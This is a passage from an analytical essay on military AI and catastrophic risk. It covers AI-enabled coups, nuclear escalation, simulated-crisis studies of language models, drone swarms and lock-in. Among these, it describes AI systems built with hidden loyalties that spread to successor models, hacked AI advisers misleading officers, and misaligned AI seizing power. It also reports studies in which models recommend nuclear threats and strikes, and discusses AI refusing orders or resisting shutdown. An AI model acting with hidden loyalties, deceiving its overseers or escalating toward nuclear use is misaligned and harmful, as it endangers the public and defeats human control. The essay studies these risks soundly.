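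Automation weakens that restraint, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a plot needs ten unit commanders, and each would go along with a probability of 80 per cent. If they decide independently, the probability that all ten join is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent. If machines that always obey replace eight of them, the probability rises to 0.8², or 64 per cent. Real officers watch one another and tend to switch sides together, so these figures can't predict the odds of an actual coup. But replacing commanders who might refuse with machines that always obey still improves the plotters' odds.

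### Obedient, disloyal and private armies

Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups is about AI much more capable than any that existed then. Such AI would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers. Forethought thinks it would free plotters from needing other people in three ways.

One way armed AI could help a small group seize power is if it is openly built to be loyal to a leader. In Forethought's example, officials facing a rival power rush to buy robot soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the robots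 arrived.

An AI system could also appear to serve the army while being secretly loyal to somebody else. Forethought considers the chief executive of an AI company best placed to arrange this, especially once AI does the company's research and few humans see the work. The chief executive could tell the AI researchers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal. Each generation would then do the same to its successor, until a compromised system runs military robots.

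Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought considers these deceptions basic and easy to discover. A coup would need a system that served one person reliably and flexibly without being detected. In 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to build such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, partly because of the amount of technical work involved. That work becomes less of an obstacle as AI takes it over.

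The remaining danger is that a few executives or officials keep the strongest AI to themselves. They could use it to hack an army's automated weapons or build their own. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its staff with AI, grows rich and builds a huge number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials. This could work even if the government's own forces used no AI.

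In each case, controlling a fraction of the armed forces may be enough to seize power. A few battalions have won coups in the past. Those coups are a better guide to a takeover by people than to one by AI, because officers who stand aside can expect to serve a human winner. Plotters often win by making success look inevitable. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers take advice from the same AI system. The plotters hack the system and use it to tell all those officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

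### When a seizure would be permanent

A seizure of power would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity permanently lost control over its future, which no coup has caused so far. Tyrannies have ended because the guards changed sides, workers went on strike, foreign armies invaded or the ruler died, and a permanent one would have to survive all of these.

Armed machines would free a ruler only from needing human guards. If AI could also do the economy's work, strikes would no longer matter, and the ruler could replace even loyal supporters. To be safe from foreign armies, the regime would have to dominate other states or hold them off indefinitely. Forethought thinks this is possible if the coup happens in the country that leads in AI, currently the United States and possibly China later, because very rapid progress might give that country an extreme advantage over all others. The regime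 might outlast the ruler if AI systems kept pursuing the ruler's goals. But if the plotters had unknowingly relied on misaligned AI, they might rule only until it took power for itself.

A regime can be permanent only if its yearly chance of falling keeps shrinking towards zero. If that chance stayed at 5 per cent, the regime would have a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a century. If it stayed at 0.1 per cent, the regime would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand years.

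Robot soldiers alone would not make a dictatorship an existential catastrophe. A dictatorship that relied on them in a moderately powerful country could be terrible and last a very long time, but outsiders could still end it. The existential risk lies in the countries at the frontier of AI, and it depends on AI that can do far more than fight. Even a temporary dictatorship there could do permanent harm if it made irreversible choices, such as which goals to give later AI systems.

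### What restriction would block

Keeping advanced AI out of armed forces closes only some of these routes. The last column of the table shows a narrower remedy, allowing armed forces to use AI that follows the law over its commanders' orders.

| Route to power | Control limit | Strict access limit | Law-following AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader gives military robots illegal orders | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it if the robots judge the orders correctly |
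| Military robots have a hidden loyalty | Blocks it | Blocks it | No help, because they only pretend to comply |
| Plotters hack automated weapons | Leaves simpler automated weapons exposed | Leaves simpler automated weapons exposed | Little help if the hackers can replace the software |
| A company secretly builds its own force | Forbids it, but somebody must detect it | Does not cover it | Helps only if the company cannot retrain its AI |
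| An AI adviser misleads officers during a coup | Does not cover it | Blocks it | Helps unless plotters have hacked the adviser |
| Civilian agencies use AI for censorship and surveillance | Does not cover it | Does not cover it | Helps only where the orders are illegal |

A strict access limit could make it easier for a company to seize power, because an army without AI would be a weaker check on a company that had the best AI. Forethought wants those who secure critical systems, including the military, to get powerful cyber tools before almost anybody else, so that they can fix weaknesses before plotters exploit them. A strict access limit would forbid this early access, which a control limit would allow. An access limit written for armed forces might also fail to cover a police force or a presidential guard, where a ruler worried about the army would want the robots. For both reasons,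 the danger of coups supports the control limit much better than the access limit.

A head of state who wanted obedient robots could try to repeal either limit, but the repeal would be visible, and equipping an army takes years. Forethought suspects that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if power were within easy reach. Even a limit that could eventually be repealed is worth having against such people.

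### Weapons that obey the law

Forethought wants developers to train military AI systems to comply with the law and refuse orders to break it, rather than asking armed forces to give up AI. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. They could fight abroad, or against invaders or hostile AI at home, but only human troops could put down a human insurrection.

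Like Torges, Forethought would also limit how much force any one person can command. Junior officers might each control a small group of machines, so that a general could direct a large force only through them. Alternatively, a large group of machines might act only on orders approved by several people, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. Like CNAS, Forethought wants armed forces to use more than one AI developer, in this case to keep a hidden loyalty in one developer's AI from spreading to the whole force.

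Under the ban on firing at citizens, a ruler would still need human soldiers to put down a protest by force, and those soldiers could side with the protesters, as some did in Sudan and Armenia. Requiring weapons to follow the law might not have helped those protesters, because soldiers who abandon a ruler are often breaking the law, which in an autocracy the ruler largely writes. Law-following weapons mainly protect countries that already have constitutional government. The autocrats who would gain most from obedient troops have little reason to adopt either rule.

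Even in a democracy, somebody has to decide what the law requires when a president and a court disagree. Forethought considers several answers and finds a danger in each. An AI that follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules gives the writer too much power. If it defers completely to a committee or a supreme court, its members could stage a coup, whereas a human army would probably ignore judges who declared themselves the legislature. An AI that interprets the text for itself may act on a loophole that no sensible person would accept. Plotters could also lie to the AI, for instance by telling it that protesters were foreign troops. Forethought most firmly recommends testing the rules and the systems on an enormous range of strange cases before any deployment.

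The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security AI to operate in accordance with applicable laws, and defines the chain of command as existing "to accomplish a lawful objective". But it also requires the systems to be steerable, meaning that people can shape their internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, and anyone able to do this could train the systems not to refuse orders. A statement of Pentagon policy in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* places responsibility for lawful use with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", which suggests that a weapon that refused an order would be seen as faulty.

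According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would let operators intervene and would require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, as well as a register of failures and near misses. The records could expose an illegal order afterwards. These provisions would strengthen human control of the machines, but they wouldn't limit how many one person could command.

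The Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command to bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters by October 2027. Vincent reports that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, officials expect the defense secretary to delegate existing powers instead. A headquarters staffed by human officers is very different from one person commanding an obedient army, and much of the command's approved mission concerns building and sustaining drones. But the command makes Forethought's question of who may command how many machines a practical one.

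People also disagree about who should write the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that Congress should set the limits on national security AI, including on unlawful domestic surveillance. The argument is even stronger for coups, since a president is barely restrained by a rule he or she can rewrite. The Wire's *Why Pentagon's Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law* objects to companies setting the limits. When Anthropic trains a model to refuse autonomous targeting, it makes a choice about the conduct of war that no voter or court has authorised.

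Forethought favours using contracts because a government cannot change their terms on its own. The White House memorandum weakens that safeguard by requiring that no company be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or prevent its use. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets the memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that wish to limit government use. The memorandum's wording is slightly narrower because it covers companies with a repeated pattern of conduct against the policy and allows waivers of up to a year.

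### Whether machines would commit fewer atrocities

Some defenders of autonomous weapons expect them to make state killing rarer, because machines do not rape or take revenge and a government can set the same rules for all of them. In many ethnic conflicts, soldiers and police kill out of prejudice, sometimes against their government's wishes, and machines under central rules could be an improvement. But in the worst state killings of the last century, governments gave the orders and the perpetrators seldom objected, so machines would probably have changed little.

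That last claim covers only the people who took part. A regime first has to find such people, and it may never give an order it expects its troops to refuse.

Automation might even weaken a repressive government. The political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson found in 2009, using two centuries of data, that mechanised armies do worse against insurgents, partly because troops in vehicles alienate the population. An army of specialised machines also has fewer people to put on the streets. An automatic gun built to shoot down missiles cannot guard a palace against a crowd, as the crew of an anti-aircraft gun could. This is a fair point about present weapons, but it would not apply to general-purpose robots.

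Not every uprising leaves a country better off, so if armed robots make a state more stable, they may sometimes spare its people a civil war. But liberal democracies are probably the least willing to turn armed robots on their own citizens, so most of the added stability would go to worse governments. For existential risk, the extreme case matters more than the average. Armed robots could reduce ordinary atrocities in most countries and still raise the chance of a tyranny that nobody can remove.

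### The price of a weapon that can refuse

A weapon that can refuse illegal orders is partly independent of its commanders, which people who fear an AI takeover want to avoid. A misaligned system could refuse any order by claiming it was illegal.

Even an AI designed to refuse unlawful orders would cause problems, because such orders are rare and most of its refusals would be mistakes. Suppose an army gives 100,000 lawful orders for each unlawful one, and its AI refuses 99 per cent of the unlawful orders but also, by mistake, 1 per cent of the lawful ones. It would refuse about 1,000 lawful orders for each unlawful one it stopped. Commanders would soon demand a way to override refusals, and someone plotting to seize power would then need only control of the override to get unlawful orders carried out.

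A partial solution is to let the AI refuse to fire but never let it attack on its own judgement or resist a shutdown. Forethought recommends a remote off-switch under human control that does not depend on the neural network behaving as intended. A mistaken refusal would then lead to a missed attack rather than a mutiny, though in a war a missed attack can still cause many deaths. The off-switch could also enable a coup, since whoever holds it could disarm the forces defending the government while a few battalions loyal to them took the capital. To prevent this, several people would have to share control of the switch, and they might not agree in time.

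Keeping humans in the decision to strike avoids some of these problems. Anthropic sought this requirement in its dispute with the Pentagon, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) describes it as a partial answer to the threat to democracy. It can only be partial because one officer could meet the requirement by approving strikes by a thousand drones, and a plotter would then need to win over one person instead of hundreds.

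## Whether military AI makes catastrophic war more likely

Governments could start a catastrophic war even if every AI system obeyed its commanders and nobody was plotting a coup. Military AI might raise the risk of such a war by making wars easier to start, speeding up clashes until people cannot stop them, or disrupting the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and control the response.

### Wars that kill fewer soldiers

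Leaders hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers will die and voters will blame them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons, even without superhuman AI, weaken this restraint by replacing soldiers. A government could then attack a weak opponent with little protest at home. Well-matched rivals would be more willing to risk small clashes, any of which could grow into a larger war.

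*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, which Anthony Aguirre wrote for the Future of Life Institute, treats American drone strikes as a precedent. The United States has shown little reluctance to use drones against targets in certain countries, and Aguirre expects other states to do the same once they can. States may also be more tempted to attack if nobody can trace the weapon to its owner.

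Bogosian, who debated the essay with Aguirre online, replies that states go to war over national interests, and that more precise weapons have not made them much more willing to fight. Body armour also saves soldiers' lives, and nobody proposes banning it for fear of encouraging war. Wars could also become considerably more common before total deaths rose. If civilians make up half of a war's dead, replacing every soldier with a machine would halve the deaths, so total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as common.

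That reasoning holds for wars of ordinary size, but it fails if one of the extra wars could turn nuclear, because a single nuclear war could kill more people than automation would save in thousands of years.

### How small a rise in risk cancels the gain

In Aguirre's comparison, the break-even rise in the probability of nuclear war is the number of lives saved divided by the number the war would kill, or 0.005 percentage points for 50,000 soldiers and a billion deaths. Bogosian suggests a larger saving. At the time of the exchange, in 2020, wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives over thirty years. Even so, the break-even rise is small:

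| Lives saved | Deaths in the nuclear war | Break-even rise in its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 billion | 0.005 percentage points |
| 50,000 | 7 billion | 0.0007 percentage points |
| 650,000 | 1 billion | 0.065 percentage points |
| 650,000 | 4 billion | 0.016 percentage points |

Aguirre cites estimates that put the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades between 0.5 and 20 per cent. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its value, expected deaths would rise by between 500,000 and roughly 150 million. Bogosian objects that both ends of this range are implausible, because one combines the lowest estimates of the chance of war and its death toll, and the other combines the highest. Middle values, of a 10 per cent chance and four billion deaths, give 40 million expected deaths, which is still about sixty times the 650,000 lives that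 automation might save. Bogosian thinks an increase of a tenth is too pessimistic, but concedes that the risk of nuclear escalation matters much more than some of the direct effects.

The calculation is just as sensitive to a decrease in risk. If autonomous weapons lowered the chance of a nuclear war by 0.005 percentage points, they would save another 50,000 lives in expectation, and a ban would forgo that benefit. Nobody can measure a change that small, especially in the frequency of a kind of war that has never happened. Aguirre's comparison shows that the effect on nuclear risk matters far more than the soldiers saved, but not whether autonomous weapons increase that risk.

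### Machines reacting to machines

Bogosian gives two reasons to think military AI might not make catastrophic war more likely. The first is that an incident is less likely to escalate if the first losses are machines. A government can accept money for a wrecked drone, but not for a dead crew. Recent history offers some support for this. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate. But if governments on both sides learn that shooting at machines is unlikely to bring retaliation, they may do it more often, and some of those incidents will involve people.

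Fast defences also discourage surprise attacks, because the attacker can't count on a human being too slow to respond. This works well for a gun that only shoots down missiles, but less well for weapons that can also attack, since a rival may fear a first strike and want to attack before it comes.

Aguirre worries that opposing AI weapons, never tested against each other, will react in ways that neither side foresaw and too quickly for anyone to step in. Commanders need to predict what their weapons will do, but an enemy who can predict it too can exploit it, so designers have a reason to make the weapons more flexible and less predictable. Each side also gains by observing, deciding and acting faster than the other. A built-in pause would help to calm things down, but the enemy could exploit it.

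Suppose each side answers every attack with one that is 50% larger. After ten exchanges, the attacks would be about 58 times their original size. This escalation would take ten days if commanders spent a day on each reply, giving them time to call one another, but less than two minutes if machines replied in ten seconds.

Trading programs have occasionally sent stock prices plunging within minutes without causing a recession, and a sudden firefight between machines might likewise end without a war. But no outside authority has the power to stop two hostile armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading and cancel mistaken trades.

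Bogosian also argues that the case against these weapons is contradictory, because they are supposed to look so safe that leaders use them freely and yet be so dangerous that they cause escalation. Both can be true, since a leader who sends drones instead of pilots sees an immediate benefit, while the risk of a wider war is uncertain, comes later, and falls on everybody. Bogosian's argument about untraceable attacks is stronger, because a government that does not know who attacked it has a reason to wait before it retaliates.

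The danger from faster warfare seems more convincing than the danger from wars being easier to wage. Speed could deprive leaders of the time in which they would have been cautious, even if they became no more aggressive. How much this adds to the risk depends on whether the first clash involves anything that either side considers vital, most clearly nuclear forces.

### AI in and around nuclear command

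In a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. The last two columns of the table show how far the two proposed limits would address them.

| Use of AI | How it could lead to nuclear war | Control limit | Strict access limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on a launch or choosing nuclear targets | An error leads straight to a strike | Covers it | Covers it |
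| Speeding up decisions | Leaders act in haste, or out of fear of a rival's AI | Does not cover advice that humans really weigh | Covers a country's own systems |
| Running systems near the nuclear force, such as power supplies | A failure spreads to warning systems or weapons | Does not cover it | Covers only military systems |
| Spreading false information | Leaders misjudge what is happening | Does not cover it | Covers only military use |
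| Hacking nuclear command | Leaders lose control, or mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack | Covers it if the system picks its own targets | Covers only military hackers |
| Finding hidden submarines and missiles | One side believes it can destroy the other's weapons first | Does not cover it | Covers it if the tracking uses advanced AI |

Only the last of these leads mainly to a deliberate war, in which a government attacks because it expects to gain. The others mostly lead to wars that neither government wanted. A state may act on wrong information, or a weapon may go off without a proper decision. A third party, such as a terrorist group that hacks a warning system, may also set two nuclear powers against each other, which Maas and colleagues call catalytic escalation.

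**Automatic launch.** The Soviet Union came closest to automating a nuclear launch with Perimeter, a Cold War system that officers could switch on in a crisis. If its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the country's arsenal almost automatically, with only a few people still involved. Few governments now seem interested in going further, and both the United States and China have said that humans should stay in control. But automation remains tempting. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more believable because it leaves people less room to back down.

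AI is more likely to enter nuclear command through systems that detect attacks. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that an AI model can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse more of the data, which could give leaders more time to decide. The model could also report an attack that is not happening. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more missiles.

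Petrov's doubt was good statistics as well as good sense. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm one day in 100,000. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms are then real. An AI that made false alarms ten times rarer would be a great improvement, but half of its alarms would still be false. The operators, having seen so few mistakes, might be much readier to believe the next one. (All these figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever real attacks are rarer than errors.)

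Leaders under pressure can also make disastrous decisions when their sensors are working. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that present systems can amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overload leaders with information during a crisis. The closest thing to a real case is the false report about a Chinese ship that AI produced for the US military during the war with Iran, though it began in conventional intelligence rather than nuclear command. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, reports experts' concern that decisions about nuclear and conventional weapons are becoming harder to separate. In the same article, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists says that, as far as the federation can tell, the Pentagon has no standing guidance on whether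 and how to use AI in nuclear command.

Fear of a rival's AI can do harm even if the AI doesn't work. A government that wrongly believes an enemy can find all its submarines has as much reason to launch early as it would if the belief were true. It might also mistake a hacker's attempt to get into an ordinary military network for an attack on its nuclear command system, if that network also carries nuclear orders.

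The control limit was the better option against coups, but the case for it is weaker when the danger is nuclear war. A control limit would stop an AI from ordering a launch, which hardly any government wants anyway, and leave most other uses alone. An access limit would cover more of those uses, but it would also forbid warning systems that might have prevented a mistake. Neither would stop narrow software from tracking submarines. A rule aimed at preventing nuclear war would probably have to name particular uses, including some that only supply information.

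### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody has seen how an AI adviser behaves in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have put language models in charge of invented countries. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2024, in which copies of the same model played eight nations and could choose actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models they tested escalated. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use, and the escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Another 2024 experiment simulated a crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than human national security experts.

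Those models are long obsolete. In February 2026 Payne published a study of three newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which played 21 two-player games as the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended move and secretly chose their actual one. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one without telling the opponent.

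At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic strike, the kind aimed at an enemy's homeland, in 76 per cent. After a nuclear action, including threats and shows of force, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Models that were losing sometimes became less violent, but no model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions, even though some were very small.

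All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, a final nuclear warning in one and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. Payne takes GPT-5.2's choice of lesser steps as a sign that its training still restrained it under pressure. A real nuclear war might also begin this way, with a leader who means to stop just short of all-out war.

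Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. In games without a deadline, it was cautious, rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of its matches. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have called it safe. Payne can't completely separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' stories, because no scenario was played both with and without a deadline.

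Other results are less alarming. In the simulations behind *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, nuclear use was usually limited and aimed at military operations. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining amid severe damage.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a much larger and simpler test. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.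 The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in between 8 and 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

These figures and Payne's 95 per cent measure different things. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average and so contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. Repetition alone therefore explains much of the gap. The rest presumably comes from opponents provoking one another and from the rules of Payne's game. A model that almost never recommends a nuclear strike may still recommend one if military officers consult it throughout a long crisis.

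The answers were also unstable. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when North Korea was asking and 10 per cent when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues point out that this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, so it is not necessarily bias. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic strike raised the rate of nuclear threats or use by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and 4 for GPT-5.2, but made no clear difference to most of the others.

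### How much the games prove

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) calls it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because they produce data about models, while a wargame is a way to study human judgment. Much of a wargame's value comes from the debrief, in which players explain their decisions. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) adds that even a model that copied human decision-making would not capture how weird individual people are.

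This seems right as a warning against predicting what presidents will do, but it does less to weaken the case for restriction, which is partly about what the models themselves would do or advise. The more serious problem for that case is that the models in the games may not resemble the ones armies would use. Researchers mostly used unmodified commercial models and gave them a short description of an invented crisis. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, perhaps further training, and officers who could ignore it. Jensen and colleagues say that such a system may behave differently and needs its own tests. They also had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether experts would have been steadier or more restrained on the same questions.

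It is not clear why the models escalate, but Panda and Reddie suspect the training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. The private discussions in which officials admit their doubts rarely reach the training data.

The goals a game sets may also cause AI players to escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When both sides set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's because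 players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, and League and Dawson do not claim to know which difference mattered.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem comes from the training texts, developers could add more writing about how to end wars and live with defeat. That may not help much if the problem comes from the goals a model is given, because armies use software to achieve objectives, and "resolve the dispute on our terms" is a fairly ordinary one. A cautious developer would test a model with the kind of goal and deadline that a real headquarters would give it.

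Wargames that use language models can do harm if armies rely on them for planning. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no such game should inform plans, doctrine or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument that auditors can check. When a model both plays a side and decides what happens next, its wording can create escalation that is then reported as a finding. Matlin thinks open-ended games should, for now, be used to look for faults in the models.

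The experiments show that several leading models of 2025 and early 2026 would recommend nuclear threats fairly readily, and that their advice could change when someone asked again or added a deadline. They cannot measure how much military use of such models would raise the probability of a real nuclear war. Even a rise of 0.005 percentage points would matter, but no experiment of this kind could detect it.

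### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Autonomous weapons might also kill on a vast scale without nuclear weapons. Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people without an army or other substantial support. By this definition, a swarm of small drones that recognise people and explode beside them would be a weapon of mass destruction, but tanks and guns are not, because killing more people with them takes more soldiers.

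The cost estimate assumes that a drone costs $100 and that half of the drones fail, so each death costs $200, or $400 if delivery doubles the cost. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million, and the drones might fit in one shipping container. Nuclear weapons can be cheaper per death once a country has them. Maas and colleagues quote an estimate of about $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb. If one killed 200,000 people, the number Aguirre expects to die in a strike on San Francisco, each death would cost about $25, not counting the aircraft. But a nuclear programme costs billions before it produces anything, and it needs materials that governments watch closely.

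Swarms might also be easier to use because they could target people by uniform, ethnicity or face and would leave buildings intact for anyone who wanted to occupy them. Aguirre fears that this selectiveness would weaken the moral objections that have helped to discourage mass killing.

Bogosian doubts that a cheap swarm could kill so many. Drones at $100 fly only about 100 metres, and those that fly several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm needs half an hour to spread ten kilometres from its container. Most people would already be indoors, and by then the noise and the news would have sent the others inside. Aguirre replies that this argument assumes weak attackers and well-prepared defenders, and that small states and their arms suppliers are more likely to be responsible for such an attack than terrorists working alone.

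Production used to be another obstacle. Maas and colleagues quote a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. Russia and Ukraine have since built millions of small attack drones. Most have human pilots, but the bottleneck is now more likely to be software, delivery or defences than the number of airframes.

Killing everyone with drones at $400 per person would cost more than $3 trillion. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin assumes a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on a drone swarm. For ten billion people, that allows $10 per drone if every drone kills one person. A billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes, so only large cargo ships could deliver them. Turchin concludes that swarms become a global threat only if general-purpose AI arrives late compared with narrow AI and manufacturing, drones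 cost less than a dollar each, defences lag behind, and armed forces want swarms as strategic weapons that can kill civilians.

The first condition already looks doubtful because general-purpose models have improved so quickly. If they keep improving, they may create larger dangers before anyone can afford ten billion drones. Turchin thinks that swarms alone are unlikely to end humanity but that they could help a world war bring down civilisation by reaching people whom nuclear weapons had missed.

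### Catastrophe and extinction

Most of these outcomes would be catastrophic but not existential. Maas and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions. A swarm that killed 100,000 people in one city would fall well short of that threshold, and they expect nearly all uses of swarms in the near future to do so too.

A nuclear war could become catastrophic within an hour. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. Smoke from burning cities could then cool the climate and ruin harvests. By one estimate, about 100 nuclear explosions over cities and industrial areas would cut American and Chinese maize and wheat production by 20 to 40 per cent for the first five years and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Scientists still dispute the models behind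 such figures.

Even this might not end humanity. Some analyses conclude that humanity would probably survive a collapse that killed more than 99.99 per cent of people, leaving fewer than 800,000 of eight billion. Others reply that the survivors might slowly die out, or rebuild a society with much worse prospects. Whether nuclear war is an existential risk depends largely on which view is right, and that has little to do with AI.

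Suppose that military AI raises the chance of a full nuclear war by half a percentage point, and that one such war in fifty permanently ruins humanity's future. The added existential risk is then 0.01 percentage points, much less than the three points or so by which withholding weapons might reduce the risk in the more favourable of the hypothetical takeover examples. Someone who cares only about existential risk should therefore probably worry more about takeover, unless they find it far-fetched. But if a full nuclear war would kill four billion people, raising its probability by half a percentage point adds 20 million expected deaths. For anyone who also counts deaths in a war that humanity survives, that is a strong reason to keep AI away from nuclear forces, even if AI systems have no aims of their own.

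The two dangers can also make each other worse. A government that is losing a war has little patience for tests and safeguards, and it may give its AI systems powers it would refuse them in peacetime.

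## Whether early military use makes later control harder

The third premise of the case for restriction is that lock-in would make it difficult or impossible for a government to take back powers it handed to AI during a war, even if it had intended to do so afterwards.

Lock-in can happen even when people keep the legal right to switch a system off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep the authority and physical access to disable an AI system but find it harder and harder to do so because they have no workable alternative. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, a definition that fits such cases. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals, maintain a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, have enough capacity to cope with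 obstacles, and keep the parts of the organisation working towards compatible aims.

An army can control AI well enough for one purpose but not for another. It might reliably strike a thousand targets a day using software that finds them, yet be unable to fight next month without that software. In that sense it has lost some control, even if the software has always worked exactly as instructed. The control that matters for existential risk is the ability to take AI out of decisions about force if a dangerous fault is discovered.

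An army could lose control of that goal in several ways, and each would leave its own kind of evidence.

| Mechanism | What would show that it is real |
|---|---|
| Skills and staff disappear | Units do worse without the software than they did before they had it |
| Forces reorganise around the software | Commanders cannot carry out their plans with the old methods and staff |
| Suppliers and commands gain an interest in continuing | Programmes survive good evidence that they do not work |
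| Secrecy hides failures | Faults persist because the people who could correct them never hear of them |
| Rivals respond | The same withdrawal costs more with each year that passes |
| Delegating killing becomes normal | Checks lapse without anyone deciding to drop them |

### Lost skills and redesigned forces

The experimental evidence on lost skills comes from civilians. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials in which people worked on fractions or reading passages with an AI assistant, which the researchers then took away without warning. In the fractions task, these people then solved 57 per cent of the problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. They also gave up more often. People don't forget how to do fractions in an afternoon, so some of the gap probably reflects lost patience rather than lost skill. An army that lost its AI software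 during a campaign might suffer from both.

An army that relies on AI can gradually lose the staff who know how to work without it. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for what remains when an organisation removes an AI system and expects its old abilities to return. The organisation may lack skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in human judgement. If 12 per cent of an army's target analysts leave each year, and it trains their successors only to check the software, 53 per cent of the analysts who could do the work unaided will remain after five years and 28 per cent after ten. The army would then need those people to teach everybody else.

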